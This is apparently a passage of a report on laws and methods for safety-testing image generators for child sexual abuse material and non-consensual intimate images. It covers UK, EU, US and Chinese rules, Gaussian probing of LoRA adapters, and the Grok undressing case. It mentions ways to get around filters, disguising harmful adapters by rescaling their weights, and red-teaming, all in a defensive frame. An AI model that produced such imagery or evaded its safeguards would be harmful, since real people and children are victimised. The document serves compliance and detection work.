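The Act sets no qualifications for testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and charities such as the IWF as examples, and according to the memorandum, the minister could also authorise government staff. AISI expects the number of authorised organisations to be small. University researchers could be authorised in principle, but the government's examples don't include them.

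Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. These offences differ between the parts of the United Kingdom because those parts have separate criminal laws.

| Part of the UK | Offences involving children | Offences involving adults |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Indecent photographs, other prohibited images, image generators, guidance on abuse | Extreme pornography, sharing intimate images, creating or requesting fake ones |
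| Scotland | Indecent photographs, image generators, guidance on abuse | Extreme pornography, disclosing intimate images |
| Northern Ireland | Indecent photographs, other prohibited images, image generators, guidance on abuse | Extreme pornography |

All three lists also include offences about obscene material and pornographic images of strangulation. Only the list for England and Wales covers creating a fake intimate image of an adult. A tester in Scotland or Northern Ireland needs no defence if creating such an image is legal there. If it is a crime or becomes one, the minister can add the offence to the relevant list by further regulations. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice both wanted the defence to apply in their jurisdictions.

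The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation and later suspend or withdraw it. Under the regulations, testers may also have to pay fees to cover the government's costs. Breaking the conditions may be made an offence, punishable only by a fine. Parliament will not vote on individual testers. According to the memorandum, the government must be able to authorise new testers quickly, or there could be gaps in testing.

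The detailed safeguards are still to come. The government has promised a group of experts to help design them. They are meant to keep illegal content from leaking, protect sensitive data and support the testers. These details matter because an authorised tester will hold some of the material that the law aims to suppress.

The design of the test can limit how many illegal images it produces. If the pass mark is no failures in 300 independent trials, the tester can stop at the first failure, because the system has already failed. A system with a real failure rate of 2% would produce its first illegal image after about 50 trials on average, and would have only a 0.2% chance of passing. The tester would create at most one illegal image, provided that each trial generates a single image and someone checks it before the next trial starts. However, one failure gives only a rough idea of how often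 the system fails.

### Possessing a model made for abuse

Testers may also need protection before they generate anything. Section 72 of the Act creates an offence in England and Wales of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so it appears to cover a LoRA adapter. The offence had not come into force by August 2026, nor had its equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

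The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) says that the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, and will not criminalise AI developers. However, an auditor who downloads a suspect adapter to inspect it would still possess it. Section 72 provides a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, even without authorisation. But defendants must prove that this was their purpose, so an auditor would be safer with an authorisation that covers possession as well as testing.

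Under a separate protection, a website that hosts models does not commit the offence by storing a file that a user uploaded, as long as it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. This gives hosts a reason to act on a warning, but the offence does not require them to look for such files.

### Calls to make testing compulsory

The testing defence would permit tests but not require them. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the IWF calls for an AI bill that would make developers test their systems before release, to ensure that nobody can adapt them to generate CSAM. Digital Watch reports in *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, another British child-protection charity, also wants compulsory testing.

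There is a good argument for making these tests mandatory. Developers who volunteer are probably those who already take the problem seriously, while the makers of "uncensored" models have little reason to come forward. The idea also seems popular: in a survey of 2,204 UK adults that the IWF published in March 2026, 78% agreed that AI companies should have to test for harms before releasing a product. But the question was about AI-related harms in general, so it doesn't show what people think of deliberately generating illegal images to test a model.

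The government has not committed to compulsory testing. When a member of Parliament asked it in January 2026 to assess the merits of the idea, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence: Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) that "no option is off the table" and pointed to the measures already in the bill.

A general duty to test would be hard to combine with a small group of authorised testers. If every developer had to run direct tests, many more organisations would have to create and store illegal images. Leaving the tests to a few authorised bodies would keep the material in fewer hands, but they would need enough staff to test every new model, and releases could be delayed.

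The IWF's proposed standard is also too strict for any test to confirm that a model meets it. A model that passes a long series of tests could still have a small failure rate, and the results reveal little about what it could do after someone retrains it. AISI accepts that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially when people can download a model and run it on their own computers. A law that required a specific test and pass mark would be easier to comply with and enforce.

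### The European Union and the United States

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and among other changes prohibits AI practices that generate CSAM. Recital 13 leaves the lawfulness of red-teaming to national law. A recital helps courts interpret a regulation, but it can't create a defence to a crime.

The prohibition refers to national law in the same way. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that it applies unless national law offers a "without right" defence. In criminal law, acting "without right" means acting without a lawful reason or authority. The same test could therefore be legal in a member state that recognises safety testing as a lawful reason and a crime in one that has no such defence. A company whose testers and servers are in different countries would have to check the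 law in each.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts testing done before a system goes on the market. This could also give developers false confidence, because the exemption doesn't protect them from criminal charges under national law. The exemption ends once the system is on the market, so an auditor who retests a released product has to consider the AI Act's prohibition as well.

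Generating CSAM is illegal in the United States whatever the purpose, according to Zewe in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. A direct test is therefore unlawful even if the developer means well. Researchers at Stanford University have proposed a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions.

Under the British scheme the government will choose the testers, whereas a safe harbour can protect anyone who meets its conditions. That would be better for independent auditors, who might never get onto a government list. But someone caught with illegal images might falsely claim that they came from a safety test. Conditions such as having to register each test in advance and report its results would make that excuse harder to use.

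### Gaussian probing

Auditors can also look for signs of a harmful capability without generating any pictures. Vinith Suriyakumar, Ashia Wilson and colleagues did this in *Evaluation without Generation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with Thorn, an American child-safety organisation. Their method, Gaussian probing, examines LoRA adapters to find those that specialise a model in CSAM.

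In outline, it works like this:

1. The program draws a set of random inputs from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. They have the same format as the compressed pictures inside the model but contain only noise.
2. It feeds them into the model with the adapter attached and records the network's internal responses at several points. There is no prompt, and the program stops before the model can finish a picture.
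3. It averages the responses into a profile of how the adapter changes the model's computation.
4. A classifier compares the profile with those of adapters already known to be harmful or harmless.

The mathematics of a single layer shows why noise can be informative. Without the adapter, a layer with weights W turns an input z into Wz. With the adapter, the result is (W + BA)z, so the adapter's contribution is

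(W + BA)z − Wz = BAz

If the entries of z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared size of this change is

E‖BAz‖² = Σᵢⱼ (BA)ᵢⱼ²

which is the sum of the squares of every entry in the matrix BA. Every part of the adapter's change therefore contributes to the response, even though the auditor has not given the model any subject to draw. A prompt, by contrast, might miss the subject that the adapter was trained on.

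The classifier can use the pattern of responses across a real network's many layers, each of which passes its altered output to the next. This pattern may differ between two adapters of similar overall strength. The size of the change in one layer wouldn't be enough to identify a harmful adapter, because an adapter for watercolours could change that layer just as much.

An obvious alternative is to train a classifier directly on the numbers stored in the adapter file. The researchers compared their method with this approach and found that only Gaussian probing reliably separated harmful adapters from harmless ones. One weakness of raw weights is that different files can have the same effect. If someone doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, then

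(2B)(A/2) = BA

Rescaling an adapter's weights can change the stored numbers while the model still generates exactly the same pictures. This might change the output of a classifier that analyzes the files, but not of one that analyzes the model's responses. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that Gaussian probing is robust to weight rescaling, which they chose as a representative way to disguise an adapter. Their result doesn't establish how well the method would work against other disguises.

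### What the accuracy figure means

The researchers tested the method on adapters for three types of model. Some were known to generate CSAM, some produced other harmful images and some were safe. Zewe reports that Gaussian probing identified the CSAM adapters with 100% accuracy.

This is a strong result, but how much it proves depends on how many adapters were tested. If a test included 60 independent CSAM adapters and the method caught them all, the real miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. If many of the adapters came from the same maker or the same training pictures, they would count as fewer than 60 independent adapters. The researchers want to repeat the test on a larger set.

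False alarms also matter, because people publish thousands of new model variants every month. Suppose a hosting site receives 5,000 adapters, 10 of them made for CSAM, and the classifier catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 60 adapters, and about 50 of them would be harmless.

A site could normally resolve such cases by generating a few pictures with each flagged adapter, but here that would break the law. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's description and history, or pass the file to the police or an authorised tester. The site could also block every flagged adapter, but that would remove some innocent users' work.

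A more basic limit for a pre-deployment audit is that the method measures how an adapter changes a model, and a new base model has no adapter. A base model might also be able to produce illegal images even if nobody has specialised it for that purpose. The researchers leave to future work whether Gaussian probing can detect harmful capabilities in base models, so for now a developer can't use it to show that a new base model is safe to release.

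Unfamiliar adapters are another open problem. The classifier's accuracy on the known examples it learned from is weak evidence of how well it will work on an adapter built in a new way or for a new kind of model. A different base model will also respond differently to the same noise, so the classifier may need a new set of labelled adapters before it can interpret those responses. A site should therefore not treat "not flagged" as proof that an adapter is harmless.

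Within these limits, Gaussian probing is practical because it takes relatively little compute, doesn't expose staff to disturbing pictures, and lets a site check an adapter before making it available. But it requires the files themselves, so an outsider with only black-box access can't use it.

### The AISI and Thorn protocol

AISI and Thorn have also published a safety protocol that deals with CSAM at every stage from training to distribution. It sets out design principles for developers to reduce the risk that people will prompt or adapt a model to generate CSAM. For platforms that host models or make them available, it suggests monitoring, limits on access and procedures for responding to misuse.

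The protocol also complements the British testing scheme by advising companies on what to do with the results. But the protocol is voluntary, so its effect depends on how many companies adopt it. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to reliably detect CSAM in training data and in a model's output.

The problem with detection in output affects even an authorised tester, who still needs to label the pictures. The people in them are invented and have no real age, so the tester has to judge how old they look. General labelling tools are often poor at this. For example, CLIP did little better than guessing when Luo and colleagues tested it on age.

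### Other indirect tests

A developer can check the training data against lists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from known illegal files. The Internet Watch Foundation's list has more than 3 million. This check doesn't involve generating any images, and it can keep known abuse images out of the training data. However, it can't detect images that nobody has reported yet, and a model might be able to produce illegal content even if its training data contained none.

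Another option is to test the input filter on its own. The auditor disconnects the image generator, sends requests to the filter and records which ones it blocks. No picture can result, although the auditor should still take legal advice about the written requests and restrict who can see them. The test doesn't measure what the generator would do if a request got through, and it is irrelevant to downloadable weights that come without the filter.

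An auditor can also test related safeguards with content that is legal to create. For example, if a developer forbids all sexual images, the auditor can check whether the system refuses to make sexual images of invented adults. A system that fails this test has a weak safeguard against sexual content in general. But passing doesn't prove that the system would refuse a request involving a child, since it may handle the two kinds of request differently. The test also carries some legal risk, because a model asked for an adult could draw someone who looks under 18. The auditor should agree with a lawyer in advance on what to do if that happens.

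None of these tests gives a failure rate for CSAM. An auditor who has used only indirect methods should list the checks and their results separately, and mark the direct test as "not performed". Entering "0 failures" in the same column as violence or self-harm would wrongly suggest that the system had passed a direct test.

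## What European Union law requires before release

A developer that has tested only indirectly for illegal images may still have to prove that its safeguards work. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned the release of image generators that readily produce non-consensual intimate material or CSAM and lack adequate protection against it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million up to €350,000.

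The Act puts most of its duties on "providers", the companies that develop a system and place it on the market. "Deployers" are those who use a system in their work. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a guide from the international hotline network INHOPE, the ban also applies to providers outside the EU if they offer their systems on the EU market.

### What the ban covers

Lawmakers added points (ba) and (bb) to Article 5 of the Act in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording. Point (ba) covers realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to that particular image or recording. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive.

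Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation makes finer distinctions for adults, which an auditor needs when writing instructions for whoever labels the test images.

| Picture made without consent | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude of a real person, in a fantasy setting | Yes, because only the person has to look realistic |
| Real person in underwear, with no intimate parts visible and no sexual activity | No |
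| Cartoon nude of a real person | No |
| Existing nude photograph with a new background | No |
| Existing nude photograph altered to show more | Yes |
| Realistic nude of an invented adult | No |

An ordinary test for "sexual content" covers forbidden sexual pictures in general, so a result such as OpenAI's figure of 0.52% for Images 2.5 doesn't show how often the system would undress a real person. Measuring that requires a separate set of prompts about identifiable people.

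Auditors can run such a test with adult volunteers who consent to specific images of themselves, because those images then fall outside point (ba). The system usually can't detect whether the person in an uploaded photograph has consented, so its response to a volunteer's photograph shows how it would respond to a stranger's. The auditor should still check national law before testing.

Volunteers are less useful for testing requests about celebrities, whom users can ask for by name. The auditor could instead check whether the model draws a recognisable, clothed likeness of the celebrity and whether it draws nudes of invented adults. A model that does both can probably draw a nude of the celebrity. For CSAM, consent is impossible, and recital 13 leaves national law to determine whether direct tests are lawful.

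### The test for providers

The Act doesn't stop a provider from developing a system with these capabilities. It restricts the release, and it does so in two situations.

One is a system whose intended purpose is to make intimate images or CSAM, such as an app for undressing people in photographs. Under recital 12, a provider that wants to sell a tool for making intimate images of consenting adults should have a reliable way to collect and prove those adults' consent.

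The other situation matters more to providers of general image generators. The Act prohibits a release if the forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, a user can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Foreseeability depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions. A model trained on pictures of nude adults is an obvious risk, as is an app that edits uploaded photographs. Foreseeable misuse counts too, so a provider can't rely on terms of use that forbid it.

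The Act doesn't define "reproducible" or state how often an attempt must succeed. If a prompt produces a forbidden image in 1% of attempts, a user who tries once will almost certainly fail, but one who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. A provider might call this output a rare accident, but a regulator might consider it reproducible because a persistent user could get it in an afternoon. The auditor should therefore rerun every successful prompt with new seeds and report the success rate for each.

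The phrase "significant technical modification" is also open to interpretation. Rewording a prompt does not modify the model, while retraining it on thousands of new pictures is probably significant. Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter, or adding a ready-made LoRA adapter, is harder to classify. A provider of downloadable weights should test the model with each of these changes, because a regulator could treat either as minor.

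Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. Under recital 12, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, limiting use, and detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report, including circumvention of the safeguards.

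### Why a provider needs test results

Article 5 doesn't require an audit or set a pass mark. But a provider can hardly show that its safeguards "demonstrably" work without testing them, because a list of installed filters shows only that the filters exist.

The best evidence would compare the system with and without its safeguards. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 independent attempts in each condition to produce intimate images from photographs supplied by volunteers. If 400 attempts succeed without safeguards and 5 succeed with them, the safeguards have cut the success rate by about 99%, from 40% to 0.5%. However, the 95% upper bound on the remaining rate is about 1%.

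This result would demonstrate a reduction but not establish that it is sufficient, because at a rate of 0.5%, a million similar attempts would still produce about 5,000 intimate images. The provider also has to show that its safeguards match the state of the art, so it should run the same test on competing products where the law and their terms of use allow it. As competitors improve, a result that was good enough for one release may not be good enough for the next.

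Under the Act, providers are also expected to anticipate deliberate evasion, so their evidence should include red-teaming, with a record of the weaknesses found, the repairs, and the results of retesting after each repair.

### Is the standard too vague?

*Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban but warned that a badly designed one could catch legitimate uses, and called for care over liability. The European Parliament's earlier version exempted systems with "effective safety measures" (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Read strictly, that wording might have left a provider exposed to liability after any failure. The final text instead requires reasonable and adequate measures.

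Providers must still guess what words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficiently" require, and they face a large fine if they guess wrong. Cautious providers may respond by blocking harmless medical and artistic images.

The recitals partly address this objection. Recital 14 justifies the ban as closely tailored because point (ba) covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent, and because providers of general systems must provide only reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 allows virtual clothes fitting and medical uses. It also protects a deployer who gets a forbidden picture by accident or who uses a poorly protected system for lawful work.

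This clarifies which pictures and users the ban covers, but not how low a failure rate must be. There is a reasonable case for leaving a number out of the law, because a rate that is tolerable in a small research tool could cause enormous harm in a product that makes billions of pictures. Any fixed number would also soon be out of date. However, lawmakers could have required each provider to choose a pass mark before testing and justify it.

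The ban already applies, but official guidance may narrow the uncertainty. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes draft guidelines that the European Commission opened for comment on 2 December. They would add to its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The draft can still change, and even the final guidelines won't bind the courts. Auditors who want regulators to accept a particular kind of test evidence can argue for it in the consultation, which closes on 8 January 2027.

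### Who will judge the evidence

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). But the Commission's AI Office will oversee many of the best-known image generators. Recital 31 gives the office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. A national authority would normally handle an undressing app built on another company's model.

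Some national authorities may not be ready to enforce the EU ban on AI nudification tools. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. A provider could therefore be questioned closely about its tests in one country and not at all in another.

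### General-purpose image models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. A model that only makes images may qualify, because recital 99 describes large generative models as a typical example, given that they can produce flexible content, including images.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a text-to-image model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the legal definition depends on what the model can do.

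Article 53 requires the providers of these models to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities
- give information about the model to companies that build on it
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

The technical documentation has to describe the training and testing process and, where applicable, the methods used to detect biases in the data. It doesn't have to include statistics on the model's output, such as how many generated images of engineers show women. A provider that releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence is normally exempt from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training content.

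Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate other models. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce the systemic risks.

A model that only generates images is less likely to cross this threshold than a large language model that also generates them. Even if a model does cross it, the evaluation may concentrate on other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, so compliance with Article 55 would not by itself show that anyone had tested the model's image generation thoroughly.

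### When an image generator is high-risk

The Act's most explicit testing rules cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots. It doesn't list general image generators.

An image generator's intended use can make it high-risk. A system that creates job advertisements and targets them at particular people might be high-risk as a recruitment tool. A generator that produces images to guide a surgeon might also be high-risk if it acts as a safety component of a medical device. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft guidelines interpret the category broadly for regulated products, and the exception for some listed uses could be narrower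 than many providers expect.

Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 9 of the AI Act requires them to test each system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", which they choose themselves but must set before testing. Most bias studies have no comparable pass mark.

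The 2026 amendments delayed these duties.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the delay to the AI Act's rules, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the exact new dates. Recital 2 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Because of the delay, a recruitment tool released in early 2027 won't yet have to meet the Act's rules on testing for bias, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

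### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Article 4a deals with the restrictions that EU data protection law places on using "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A developer may need such data to find out whether its system treats groups differently.

The AI Act originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a now extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Unequal depictions of ethnic groups in job advertisements might qualify, but a tendency to draw rose gold laptops for women probably wouldn't.

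Many image audits don't need the permission to process special categories of personal data. A fictional person in a generated image has no personal data, and gender and age aren't special categories even when the person is real. But a developer may need the permission to record the ethnicity of identifiable people in its training photographs, or to measure an attribute classifier's error rates on labelled photographs of real people.

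It would then have to meet all the following conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents and controls that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
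- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The condition on synthetic data may be hard to meet. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured classifier accuracy on generated faces alone, so a developer might have to explain why it needs real ones. One good reason is that the generated faces may be unusually easy to classify. Another is that the developer wants to find biases in the training photographs, which it can't do with generated faces.

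The ban on sharing also limits who can carry out the audit. A developer that relies on Article 4a cannot send its ethnicity labels to an outside auditor or upload the labelled photographs to another company's vision-language model. An auditor could write the analysis code, have the developer's authorised staff run it, and receive only totals, which must not allow anyone to identify individuals. The deletion rule may also leave the developer with no labelled photographs when it wants to repeat the audit on a later model.

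Article 4a removes a legal obstacle for developers who want to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category, but it expressly creates no duty to do so.

### Very large platforms and the Grok case

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law, puts extra duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks of their services every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. Article 35 requires them to take measures to reduce these risks.

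An image generator may not count as a very large platform on its own, but a platform that builds one into its service may have to assess the generator before launch. The Commission's investigation of the social network X will test how far this duty extends.

X includes Grok, a chatbot that can generate and edit pictures. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to remove the person's clothes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of abuse images showing children at 23,000 or more. The AI Act's ban did not yet apply, so the DSA was the more relevant EU law on platform safety.

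X had published three annual risk reports, and none of them assessed Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, a platform couldn't avoid assessing an integrated image generator by treating it as a separate product. The reports had other weaknesses, such as classing the spread of CSAM as a low risk in a report that described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area".

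The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about the case. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting infringements for which it had been fined €120 million. That settled a separate dispute and did not resolve the Grok investigation.

Recent cases against other platforms suggest what the Commission expects from a risk assessment. In November, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendations could lead users into harmful sequences of videos (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). It has also preliminarily found that Meta failed to assess the severity and probability of scam advertisements, or the tactics that scammers kept using (European Commission, *Commission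 preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms such a finding, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

These cases don't concern image generators, and both companies can still respond. But by the same reasoning, a platform launching a photo editor should examine the wordings that people use to get around filters and estimate how often they work. It could use the kind of test described above. The DSA doesn't require such a test, so a platform might instead submit a written assessment without failure rates, though the Commission might not accept it.

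The DSA also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these audits as assessments of the platforms' safeguards. Because the audits follow an annual schedule, they do not replace testing a new image tool before its launch.

For AI systems inside very large platforms, recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the DSA assessments and audits the starting point for supervision. The AI Office can still enforce the AI Act separately, but authorities need the company's agreement to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other. A damaging test result in a DSA case therefore might not automatically become evidence under the AI Act.

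Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs a new ban when it could enforce the DSA more vigorously. That is a fair criticism of the response to Grok, but the DSA requires risk assessments only from the largest services. The ban also covers small websites that undress people in photographs, which better enforcement of the risk assessment rules would not have reached.

### Marking generated pictures

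Providers must also mark generated images in a machine-readable way. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. An auditor can test this by cropping, compressing and resizing a sample of images, then measuring how many marks the detector still finds, though the Act doesn't specify this test. Jarovsky reports that the grace period for systems released before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the same kind of limit for smaller companies.

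### Which duties require an audit

| Duty | Main concern | Is a test compulsory before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on intimate material and CSAM | Safety | Not expressly, but the provider needs evidence that its safeguards work |
| General-purpose models | Documentation | No |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Safety | Evaluation and red-teaming are compulsory, though not specifically for images |
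| High-risk systems | Safety and bias | Yes, once the delayed rules apply |
| Article 4a | Bias | No, it only permits the use of sensitive data |
| DSA, for very large platforms | Safety and discrimination | A risk assessment is compulsory before critical launches, but the method is open |
| Machine-readable marks | Identifying AI images | Not expressly, but the marks must work |

For an ordinary image generator, EU law therefore creates much more pressure to test for sexual abuse than for demographic bias. A small company could release a model that draws every engineer as a man without breaching any duty in the table, as long as the model has no high-risk use. It would find it much harder to defend releasing a photo editor it had never tested on pictures of real people.

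## What other countries' laws and technical standards require

EU law doesn't specify which tests the provider of an ordinary image generator must run or what score the generator must reach. China comes close to specifying both. It requires providers to assess public image generators before launch, and a national standard sets sample sizes and pass marks. Elsewhere, some laws ban a particular output, which makes testing prudent, and most technical standards describe methods that developers can choose to follow. Britain's testing defence will permit certain tests without requiring them.

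| Rule | What it covers | Test before release | Who tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative services, including images | Security assessment | The provider, then the regulator | In force |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | The same services | Tests with sample sizes and pass marks | The provider or a firm it chooses | In effect, formally voluntary |
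| Minnesota's nudification law | Tools that undress people in photographs | None prescribed, but the output is banned | Left to the company | On hold since October 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools | Bias audit every year | An independent auditor | In force, but not for image generators |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Generative AI of all kinds | Suggested | The developer | Voluntary |
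| ISO and IEC documents | Mostly management and bias in general | Varies | The developer or a certifier | Voluntary |

### China's security assessment

China's main rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API. Research and internal use are exempt. Article 4 requires effective measures against discrimination based on race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). This duty applies from the choice of training data to the finished service, but the article doesn't specify how to measure discrimination or set a passing threshold.

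Article 17 requires a security assessment and an official filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase suggests social networks, but regulators generally apply it to any generative product that the public can use, including image generators, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in 2024. Their accounts sometimes conflicted, but the process usually went like this:

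1. The provider files its algorithm with the authorities, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its own model and submits a self-assessment report, along with its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It creates test accounts for the provincial internet regulator. The regulator or its contractors try the product, and the provider adjusts the model until the regulator is satisfied.
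4. The provincial regulator passes the application to the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes a list of successful filings.

The last step also appears in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government (广州市工业和信息化局). The algorithm filing in the first step comes partly from an older regulation on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that this regulation also covers image generation.

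The third step sets China apart, because officials can test a generator before the public sees it and delay its launch. The regulator doesn't publish its test questions or the names of applicants that failed to satisfy it, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the tests cover or how demanding they are. Bit Wise's sources agreed that content control was the priority.

Providers in China had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). In August 2024 there were 190. Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration for products that call a model someone else has already filed. The notice doesn't separate image generators from chatbots.

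Apple's App Store Connect now also has a page where developers can submit generative AI declarations for apps they distribute in mainland China (TechNode, *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China*, 2026).

However, a completed filing is weak evidence of safety. In December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety. *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in the newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives the results of the bureau's inspections of filed and registered services that year. Most operators had concentrated on reducing wrong statements in their models' output, but lacked verifiable controls over what the models produced and how data was used. The bureau also warned that a company building on a filed model must complete its own registration and assessment.

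That warning matters for image products, since two products built on the same model can behave differently.

### The national standard's tests

The standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, gives providers a detailed method for carrying out their own assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

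| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
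| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Unauthorised use of a likeness, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical information | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the provider decides how to distribute the rest. The provider also needs two other banks of at least 500 questions each, one of requests the model should refuse and one of requests it should answer. It must update all three banks every month.

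The provider then draws random samples and compares the results with the pass marks:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Generated content, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Requests the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
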